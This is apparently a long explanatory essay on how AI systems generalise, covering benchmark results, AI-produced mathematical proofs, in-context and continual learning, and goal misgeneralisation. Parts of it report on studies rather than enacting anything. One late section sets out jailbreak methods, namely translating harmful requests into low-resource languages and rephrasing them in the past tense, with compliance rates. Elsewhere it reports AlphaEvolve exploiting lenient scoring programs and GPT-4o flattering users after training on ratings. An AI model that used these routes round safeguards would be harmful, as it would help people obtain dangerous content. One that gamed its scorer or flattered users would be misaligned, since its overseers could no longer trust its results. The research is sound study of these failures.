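Models with nearly equal scores on the grid puzzles can differ greatly on the games. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and 92.5% and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored almost four times as high as Sol. The harness probably accounts for part of this, given what OpenAI found. The gap is even wider between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model. Both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and a little over 80% on ARC-AGI-2, but on ARC-AGI-3 Sonnet scored 72.4% and Inkling 2.6%. Their harnesses may also have differed.

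*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, a 2025 paper by Matteo Boglioni and colleagues, examines the same question more systematically. The researchers further trained models from two openly available families, OLMo2 and OPT, and measured them repeatedly during this training on several out-of-distribution tests. As with effective robustness in image recognition, they removed the part of each score that could be predicted from performance on familiar data. They then checked whether the remaining parts of the scores on different tests still rose and fell together.

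The experiment showed no general pattern. Results on two tests could be positively related in one model and negatively related in another. The experiment followed models through narrow further training, so it doesn't rule out a common ability to cope with new tasks that grows over a large model's whole development. But a developer who picks the version of a model that does best on one unfamiliar test may get one that does worse on the next.

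## Unsolved problems in mathematics and science

Outsiders can't show that a private puzzle is new to a model. Unsolved problems seem to avoid this difficulty. If nobody has solved a problem, the training data can't contain a solution, so a system that solves it must have worked something out.

A problem is usually called "unsolved" when experts know of no solution, so solving one does not necessarily show that a model has gone beyond its training. A solution may have been published without the experts noticing, in which case the model can copy it. Or the solution may follow from published results by a short step that nobody had tried. The model has then combined known parts in a new way, which could be anything from routine to brilliant.

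### Answers already in print

Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a website that lists problems the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed in a post that GPT-5 had solved ten that were previously unsolved (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloom replied that his site calls a problem open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had solved the problems, and Weil deleted his post. The search was useful because Bloom had missed those papers, but GPT-5 had not solved the problems itself.

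AI systems have since solved Erdős problems that really were open. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, write that many of these were obscure and needed only straightforward changes to well-known techniques. They name three famous exceptions, including the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. An OpenAI model disproved it in May 2026. According to vzocca, in *A Discovery by Accident?*, the proof combined three existing bodies of mathematics in a way nobody had before. So even this result, which Bloom counts as a watershed, consisted largely of known parts, as does much of what human mathematicians publish.

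### AlphaEvolve

If a computer can score candidate solutions, a system can propose a great many, keep the best and build on them. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, works like this:

1. A person writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any candidate.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier candidates from its store and puts them, with their scores, into a prompt.
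3. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the changed program. AlphaEvolve stores the promising ones, keeps some variety among them, and goes back to step 2.

The learned part is Gemini, which generates changes that are far more likely to help than random edits. People programmed the evaluator and the rules for storing and picking candidates. The search repeats steps 2 to 4. Gemini's weights stay fixed throughout, whereas reinforcement learning with checkable rewards would use the scores to change them.

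AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve's method takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Gemini repeatedly improved a program that searches for such methods numerically, and that program found this one. Anyone can confirm the result by multiplying it out. The saving compounds when larger matrices are split into blocks, so the work of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices grows as *n* to the power 2.79 instead of 2.81.

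DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve without its evolutionary loop and with only a smaller language model. Each version did worse, so the search and the language model's learned suggestions both contributed.

The method can only be as good as the program that scores its solutions. Later in 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it readily exploited mistakes in the scoring, for example by submitting degenerate solutions to a checker that was too lenient. Most open problems also require a proof rather than an object that a program can score.

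### Sixty-eight problems under fixed conditions

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms or from earlier results. The kernel can't determine whether the statement being proved correctly expresses the famous problem, so a person has to check that.

Epoch AI used Lean for FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems on his site, requiring that a solution by a person would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture. It has no internet access but can search a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Every model gets the same harness and one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

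A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. The harness let Astra spend too much because OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore excluded a third solution, which cost $405. They then gave Astra more attempts, some with larger budgets or a modified harness. Across all attempts, it solved five.

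| Subject of the conjecture | Astra's result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of numbers with distinct sums | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| Graphs that are nearly two-colourable | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| Prime factors of sums | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| Trees inside graphs | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates for graphs that avoid a pattern | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

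Erdős made his conjecture about distinct sums in 1931. Take the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8. All 16 ways of selecting some of them, including selecting none, give different totals. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. For a set of *n* numbers, doubling gives a largest number equal to 50% of 2^*n*, and the best earlier construction lowered this to about 22%. Erdős conjectured that the percentage could not go below some fixed limit above zero. Astra disproved this by showing that large enough sets can make the percentage as small as desired. Bloom has since rewritten the argument in a form he finds more natural.

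It is very unlikely that Astra copied these solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the latest published knowledge cutoff of any model tested was June 2026, before anyone is known to have solved the problems. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom also counted three distinct arguments among Astra's six disproofs of the graph-colouring conjecture and three among its four proofs of the conjecture about prime factors. A model reproducing a forgotten paper would probably have given the same argument each time. Astra's two disproofs of the conjecture about distinct sums were essentially the same, so they don't add to this evidence.

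Spending more on computing power at run time also led to more solved conjectures. The benchmark run solved two for roughly $20,000, and all the attempts together solved five for more than $220,000. Of the other 63 conjectures, 56 remained unsolved after two to five complete attempts each. Because the conditions were fixed, the harness can't explain why Astra beat the other four models, but the experiment doesn't show whether Astra led because of more training compute, better data or better methods. The scores may also understate what all five models can do, because a model can find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean.

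### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's proof describes a vortex that tightens and spins faster and faster while its total energy stays finite.

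International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that roughly 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, exchanging 2.7 million messages and writing about 130 billion tokens, over two-fifths as much text as GPT-3 trained on. Another model then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI described the model behind the agents as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", so neither the model nor the scale of the search alone explains the result.

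Two weeks later, mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. Gómez-Serrano thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the result as a forced version of the problem, in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The Clay Institute's official wording allows such a force.

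The bigger dispute is about where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician who works at Anthropic, had been proving breakdown for related equations, following a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa began. OpenAI says it started its own effort on 1 September after hearing rumours of their success. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the two alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied. Outsiders can't settle this from the proof. The open-problem argument rules out published solutions but not private drafts, and even a rumour can tell a team which problem is likely to be solvable.

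### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts from the same unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they form 372 groups of results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. On average, each took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning in ChatGPT Pro. These results therefore depend far less on a huge search than the Navier–Stokes proof did.

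Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed OpenAI's claims four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems attempted. A complete Lean proof accompanied 42% of the results, but nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

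One paper proves the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A mathematician quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) said the proof would have earned a person "an instant Fields Medal". Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, among those not checked in Lean. By late October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of Epoch AI's 68 conjectures, many of them through this release.

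Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, nobody can tell whether the successes cluster in areas where known techniques had gone unused. Several mathematicians also doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the more specialised questions, and suggested that the model posed them itself. If it did, it may have favoured questions close to what it could already answer. Posing a good question is also a skill, though, and Epoch AI's test doesn't measure it.

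### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-checked result is a more recent one, a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge made with Anthropic's Claude and released on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. A day later, two organisations that develop Lean and its main library certified both the proof and the formal statement. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy of the code, so that nothing hidden in the original files could interfere. Jennifer Nielsen, a physics graduate student, has claimed to find a fatal flaw, but Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* (2026) reports that, according to the experts, everything has held up.

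Claude could hardly have copied this, since mathematicians had been looking for a proof since 1859. But Claude shared the work with Alpöge, who started from a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them.

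According to Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London calls the proof largely a victory of human mathematics because it rests on structures that people built. Her point is compatible with Alpöge's account, since a model can take a decisive step that no person had managed and still depend on its training for everything that step uses. How large Claude's step was will remain unclear until someone understands the argument, and the machine-written draft is more than 250,000 pages long.

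### Whose ideas

Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether its ideas are new. Novelty was the issue in August, when OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems and some mathematicians accused it of research misconduct over missing citations (Howlett, 2026, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a note by one mathematician, gives the example of a paper that presented the use of a certain mathematical transform as its first innovation, although an uncited 2016 paper had already used it prominently. The mathematician is sure that the older paper was in the training data. That is likely but unproven, and the model could have found the idea independently. Either way, one of the ideas used to solve the problem had been published while the problem was still open.

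In early December, thezvi mentioned an OpenAI paper that may do theory-building, which means developing new concepts instead of only solving an existing problem. thezvi also mentioned a dispute over missing citations, similar to the earlier argument, that challenges this reading. Theory-building would be a more ambitious kind of novelty than anything described so far. It is also harder to establish, because a theory has no agreed statement to formalize in Lean. Anyone who claims a theory is new has to know the literature, as Weil's critics did.

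People can disagree about what a result means even when it is stated formally. OpenAI also claimed progress on Yang–Mills theory, the subject of another Millennium Prize problem, and gave the material to a group of outside experts. Peter Woit of Columbia University writes in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the experts mainly checked whether the Lean code matched the claims in words. He rejects claims that the work solves half of the prize problem, and he sees in it few of the new ideas that the subject needs. OpenAI described another part of the 1,147-page manuscript as completing the Standard Model of particle physics. Woit thinks that part is very likely worthless, but he had only looked at it quickly.

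### Unpublished findings in the laboratory

Laboratory science has no equivalent of Lean. Scientists may also share unpublished findings with a model while they work. For example, a research group might study an enzyme for years and describe its findings to a model, which then proposes how the enzyme works.

The absence of that proposal from the scientific literature would prove little, because the model's input may have contained the essential facts. The model could still have contributed something, such as a connection that the researchers had missed. To find out, someone would have to compare the model's input with its output, and then test in the laboratory whether what the model added is correct.

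## Learning during use and after release

When researchers describe their unpublished findings to a model, it can use them for the rest of the conversation. But its weights normally don't change after release, so the next conversation starts without that information unless the software running the model saves notes or someone trains it again.

### Examples in the input

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 and tested how much it could learn from its input alone. They typically gave it 10 to 100 solved examples of a task, then a new case to solve. In one task, the model had to remove random symbols from the middle of a word. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and larger models gained more from them.

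Brown's team could not tell whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks or recognising tasks it had seen in training. A few dozen translated sentences are too few to teach French, so GPT-3 must have learned French in pretraining, and the examples in the prompt only showed that the task was translation. Using a made-up word defined in the prompt is more likely to involve new learning.

Part of the mechanism is known. Transformers contain attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of heads that continue repeated patterns. Suppose a story mentions "Mrs Plimsock" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The first head has marked each word with the word before it. The second finds the word marked "Mrs", which is "Plimsock", and makes it more likely to come next. This works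 for names that never appeared in training, because the rule doesn't depend on what the words are.

These induction heads form early in training, just when models suddenly get better at using their input. Removing them from small models greatly reduced that ability. For large models, the evidence was only correlational.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) found that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads for learning a task from examples. These heads produce a function vector, a list of numbers that represents a task such as "give the opposite". Adding the vector to a model's internal calculations can make it do the task without any examples. The researchers disabled heads of each kind in 12 models with up to 7 billion weights. Disabling the function-vector heads badly hurt accuracy. In models with more than a billion weights,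 disabling induction heads that weren't also function-vector heads hurt about as little as disabling heads at random. Olsson's team had used a different measure, which was how much easier the 500th token of a text is to predict than the 50th. The two accounts are also connected, since many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

### When a model works out a new task

A function vector could represent a task the model already knew, so its existence doesn't answer Brown's question. Raventós, Paul and colleagues addressed that question with small transformers and invented tasks in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). In each task, eight hidden multipliers turned eight input numbers into one output, with some random noise added. The model saw up to 16 examples and had to predict the next output. The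 researchers chose how many different tasks the training data contained.

They compared the model with two ideal methods:

- The first keeps a list of the training tasks, checks how well each one fits the examples, and averages them accordingly. Nothing does better on the training tasks, but it can't handle a task that isn't on the list.
- The second is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the multipliers from the examples themselves. It works for new tasks too.

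With up to about 64 training tasks, the model behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards the second, ridge regression. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below that range, extra examples of the same tasks made the model rely more on its list of training tasks, and above it they brought the model closer to ridge regression.

Above the turning point, the model's success on new tasks depended on fitting the training tasks slightly less well than it could have. Bigger models also needed a greater variety of training tasks before they generalised. For a model with half as many layers and narrower internal representations, the turning point was only about 2,900 tasks. This is evidence that variety has to grow with size, and it agrees with the earlier argument that a larger network can store a larger table of answers.

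The new tasks in this experiment were new instances from the same distribution as the training tasks. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested tasks from outside the training distribution. They used ten multipliers, which can be pictured as an arrow in ten dimensions, and trained each model only on arrows within a certain angle of a fixed arrow. When that angle was less than about 120°, models did well inside the training region and worse outside it. When it was larger, they did well everywhere, even on arrows pointing almost opposite to the fixed one.

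That is real extrapolation, but from very broad training. In ten dimensions, about 94% of directions lie within 120° of a given arrow. Training within 90°, half of all directions, was not enough. With noisy examples, the required angle rose to about 135°, which covers over 99% of directions.

All these tasks also had the same form. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023) describes transformers trained on several types of function. They were very good at picking the right type from examples, but did poorly on blends of two types and failed on functions outside their training distribution.

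### Longer inputs as a way to learn more

If a model can learn from its input, a longer input should let it learn more. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has a window of 1.05 million, enough for all of *War and Peace*.

Models don't use all of that space equally well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports tests of 26 models on questions about documents. When the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, every model became less accurate, by a median of 10.4 percentage points. Most also invented more answers about people or things that the documents didn't mention. Stronger models handle long inputs better when the questions are simple. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks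 Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6, did well at 128,000 tokens, but their accuracy collapsed when the researchers made the questions harder.

Models also have trouble learning from shorter inputs. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write material that models could not have learned in training, such as the laws of a fictional country or the manual for an invented product. The inputs averaged about 10,000 tokens. Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so the tasks required learning from the input. The models did worst, at 11.8%, when they had to find a pattern in data or simulate a system instead of applying stated rules.

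Strict marking may explain some of these low scores. Each task has about 17 criteria written by experts, and a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each one would meet all 17 only about one time in six. Newer models may do much better, given how well GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of unfamiliar games.

Training on long texts also has a drawback. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained small models on the same number of tokens from long books but varied how much text each model could see at once. Scores on tests of language understanding peaked when models could see about 2,000 tokens at once, then fell as that amount grew. They also further trained Qwen3 models on exam questions with documents attached. The more relevant the documents were, the worse the models later did without them. Training does less to store information in a model's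 weights when the model can look that information up in the text.

### Notes and stored memory

Developers can also keep information outside the model. The software around the model saves notes as text and adds the relevant ones to the input of later conversations. The memory features in chatbots such as ChatGPT work roughly this way. The weights don't change, so this is in-context learning from saved text.

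Notes can replace much of a model's context. Belcak's team gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.5 long tasks in software, research and customer service, and frequently condensed the record of each model's actions. Accuracy fell little or not at all. On software tasks, it didn't collapse even when the model started afresh from a condensed record after every action. Short inputs are also cheaper. For three openly available models, generating a token cost 3.6 to 7 times as much with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one.

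Notes suit these tasks because the important details, such as which file is broken or what the customer wants, are easy to write down. Rafael Rafailov of Thinking Machines complained in a 2025 talk that for today's models "every day is their first day of the job", according to VentureBeat. Notes make that first day easier, as a predecessor's handover file would. They help less with skills that improve through practice and are hard to put into words. The specialists who wrote MYCIN's rules also had trouble putting such skills into words.

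Notes can also interfere with each other. *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning* (2026) describes how this can happen to tasks placed one after another in the same input, even though the model's weights don't change.

### Changing the weights for one task

Test-time training, which the best ARC-AGI-1 competition entry of 2024 used, does change the weights, but only for the task at hand. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues described a version for the same grid puzzles that year:

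1. A program takes the puzzle's few solved examples and treats each in turn as the question and the others as its examples. It makes more of these practice puzzles by rotating and mirroring the grids.
2. It trains a small set of extra weights on them.
3. The model answers the real question, and the program discards the extra weights.

This raised accuracy up to sixfold over similar models without it. Part of the improvement came from human knowledge that a rotated puzzle usually follows the same kind of rule. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 57.8% on a varied set of difficult language tasks with ten examples each, where that knowledge is less useful.

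A change in weights may also improve a model's results without giving it a new ability. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports updates that raised the share of new problems a model solved from 40.8% to 59.1%, with no examples in the input. Sixteen worked solutions in the input raised it to 67.4%. But adding a trigger phrase to the unchanged model's prompt gave 59.0%, so the update had probably brought out an ability the model already had.

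### Why lasting updates are hard

Making such changes permanent would let a model accumulate skills, which researchers call continual learning. The main obstacle is that new training tends to overwrite old skills. For example, the two-weight model from the first section settled on 10*x* − 16.7 after training on *x*² between 0 and 10. If its developer then trains it only on examples from 10 to 20, it will settle on 30*x* − 216.7. Its answer at *x* = 15 improves from 133.3 to 233.3 (the right answer is 225), but its answer at *x* = 5 worsens from 33.3 to −66.7 (the right answer is 25). This happens because both answers depend on the same two weights, and the new examples include no values below 10 that would reveal the growing error there.

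A large network has enough weights to learn a new skill and keep an old one, but ordinary training does nothing to protect the old skill. In 2025 Kevin Lu and colleagues at Thinking Machines measured the loss of earlier skills when they taught an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model the contents of a company's internal documents.

| Training | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
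| None | 18% | 85% |
| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% ordinary chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

The third row shows the oldest remedy, mixing in material that exercises the old skills. This also works for the two-weight model, whose answer at *x* = 5 returns to 33.3 after training on examples from 0 to 20. But Lu's model learned less about the documents from the mixture. For the last row, the newly trained model wrote answers to ordinary requests, and the original model scored every token. Training towards those scores restored nearly all the lost skill without erasing what the model had learned from the documents.

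Another remedy is to change fewer weights. Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model that draws on only a few of its many memory slots for each token. They updated only the slots used much more for the new facts than for ordinary text. Scores on unrelated questions fell by 11% with this method, by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights, and by 89% when they trained all of a model's weights. All three methods taught the new facts about equally well.

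The form of the new material also affects how well a model learns from it. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study material from a passage. After training on that material, it answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing the passage, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Repeated updates still made it forget some of what it had learned from earlier passages. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) likewise found that Qwen3 models taught twenty facts one after another were better able to use a new fact in unseen questions after training on varied examples than after repetition.

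These experiments used fairly small models and short series of updates. They show that forgetting can be greatly reduced, but they are still some way from producing a model that learns something new every day for years.

### Systems that already learn from use

Some widely used systems update their weights based on how people use them. In 2022 ByteDance described a recommendation system that trains on users' clicks and updates the live version within minutes. In 2025 the company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, reported that it retrained its autocomplete model on whether users accepted the model's suggestions, and released new versions several times a day. The model handled over 400 million requests a day. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often.

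Both systems do a narrow job and get a clear signal from every use. Each also trains one model for everyone, so the autocomplete model's weights don't adapt to an individual programmer's habits. General chatbots don't get such a clear signal. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes chatbots' weights as "frozen in time" after training. There is no good public evidence that any leading chatbot changes its weights while people talk to it, though companies do train later versions on some users' conversations.

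### How much data people and machines need

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that today's models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He thinks this is a basic weakness that scaling alone won't fix. The most obvious evidence for his view is the amount of data models need.

A child has typically heard fewer than 100 million words by age 13. GPT-3 trained on about 225 billion words, over 2,000 times as many, and Qwen3 trained on about 27 trillion, over 270,000 times as many. These word counts assume about 1.33 tokens per word.

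The comparison with children is unfair to AI models in some ways. Models such as Qwen3 learn 119 languages and several sciences, which no child does. In the 2023 BabyLM contest, where models could train on at most 100 million words, the best entries beat some models trained on trillions at tests of grammar and language understanding. Children also learn from what they see. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has estimated that they take in about 2 megabytes of visual data a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in their first four years, which is close to the size of Qwen3's training text. But most of that visual data is repetitive, and children born blind learn to talk well.

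Driving is a similar case. Transformer's reporter needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida, whereas Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles. If she averaged 30 miles an hour, the cars have driven over 100,000 times as far. But Waymo's total overstates the distance its software needed, because the cars drove much of it after they were good enough to carry passengers. The reporter had also spent years learning to see, move and predict what other people would do before she started driving.

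*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) attributes people's ability to learn from little data to such prior knowledge, which comes from evolution, experience or both. If this is right, it is fairer to compare an adult with a model that has finished its training, each facing something new. In that comparison, the gap is smaller and sometimes reversed, as Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3's games showed. Sutskever's claim is well supported for training from scratch, but it is no longer obviously true of everything a trained model learns from its input.

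### Whether models need to keep learning

Some people argue that long inputs, notes and regular retraining may make continual learning unnecessary. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said in interviews that the lack of continual learning may not be a barrier. Belcak's results support this for tasks that a model can finish in one job, but they don't test whether it gets better at a job over months. GPT-5.6 Sol's context window holds about 790,000 words. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 53 hours to read that much, which is little more than a new employee's first week. Condensed notes can cover a much longer period, but they leave things out. Retraining doesn't have this limit, but it happens on the company's schedule and, so far, mostly teaches models what is useful to everyone.

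In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton argue for AI agents that learn over years from the results of their own actions, with rewards based on measurable effects such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam results. They expect human data to run short in fields such as mathematics and science, and to limit systems to what people already know. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more through practice. Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this approach, and raised over $1 billion for it in April 2026, according to Transformer.

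AlphaProof, like self-play in Go, is strong evidence that the method works where a program can check each attempt. It is weaker evidence that the method would work in medicine or teaching, where results arrive late and have many causes, and a reward can favour the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days, and OpenAI later said the ratings had probably contributed to the flattery.

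## How trained behaviour carries over to situations nobody trained for

GPT-4o's flattery probably came in part from a reward that measured the wrong thing. But a system can learn the wrong aim even when the reward measures exactly what its developers want. If two aims earn the same reward in every training case, the reward gives the system no reason to favour the right one. The system may then follow the wrong aim in a new situation where the two conflict, and it may still have the abilities it learned in training.

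Whether people can control a system in an unfamiliar situation depends on whether its abilities and its intended aim both carry over. If its abilities fail, the system is useless there and may cause accidents. If its abilities carry over but the intended aim doesn't, it will work competently towards something nobody wanted.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. A program kept generating new levels, so the network couldn't memorise a route, but the coin was always at the far right.

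The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The network still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had worked equally well in every training level, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

Langosco's team call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by two conditions. The system earns little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour would be more probable from an agent pursuing some reward than from a policy pursuing none. A CoinRun character that falls into the first pit meets only the first. The team could calculate these probabilities only for a tiny grid world, and for CoinRun they inferred the goal from where the character went.

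A success rate can hide this failure, because a character running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), a baseline agent got the moved coin 55.5% of the time. A normally trained agent got it only 3.6 percentage points more often, perhaps just because it was better at staying alive.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) placed it anywhere in the last fifth of each training level, and their agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. The intended goal carried over to new positions because going right no longer reliably earned the reward.

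An aim can also fail in new situations if it never matched the reward perfectly. In another of Langosco's games, the agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned points. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were worthless.

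### Instructions and refusals

Language models often carry the intended behaviour over to new kinds of task. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a model with 137 billion weights to follow written instructions on about 60 collections of language tasks, then tested it on kinds of task left out of that training. It beat GPT-3, a slightly larger model without this training, on 20 of 25 tests. The same training made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at the left-out tasks. A year later Google trained models on about 1,800 tasks, and much smaller models improved too, though they also had a different design.

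Training a model against harmful output in one language can also reduce it in others. In 2024 Xiaochen Li, Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach trained multilingual models on English examples to prefer harmless continuations of a text over toxic ones. For one model with 1.3 billion weights, the average share of toxic continuations across 17 languages fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

Refusals have carried over less reliably. In 2023 Yong, Bach and Cristina Menghini translated harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but it complied with 79% in at least one of the four languages. In 2024 Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion rephrased harmful requests as past-tense questions about how people used to do something. With 20 rewordings of each request, GPT-4o's compliance rose from 1% to 88%. Adding past-tense examples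 to a model's training largely removed the weakness, another case in which wider training coverage helped.

In 2023, Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt attributed such failures to safety training covering far fewer languages and formats than pretraining does. A model can therefore understand a request in a form in which it was never trained to refuse, and its tendency to refuse carries over to fewer forms than its ability to understand.

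Those particular gaps are old, and companies have since added safety training and separate filters. But in December 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that it had found ways round the safeguards of every system it had tested, although some newer ones took its experts much longer.

### Insecure code

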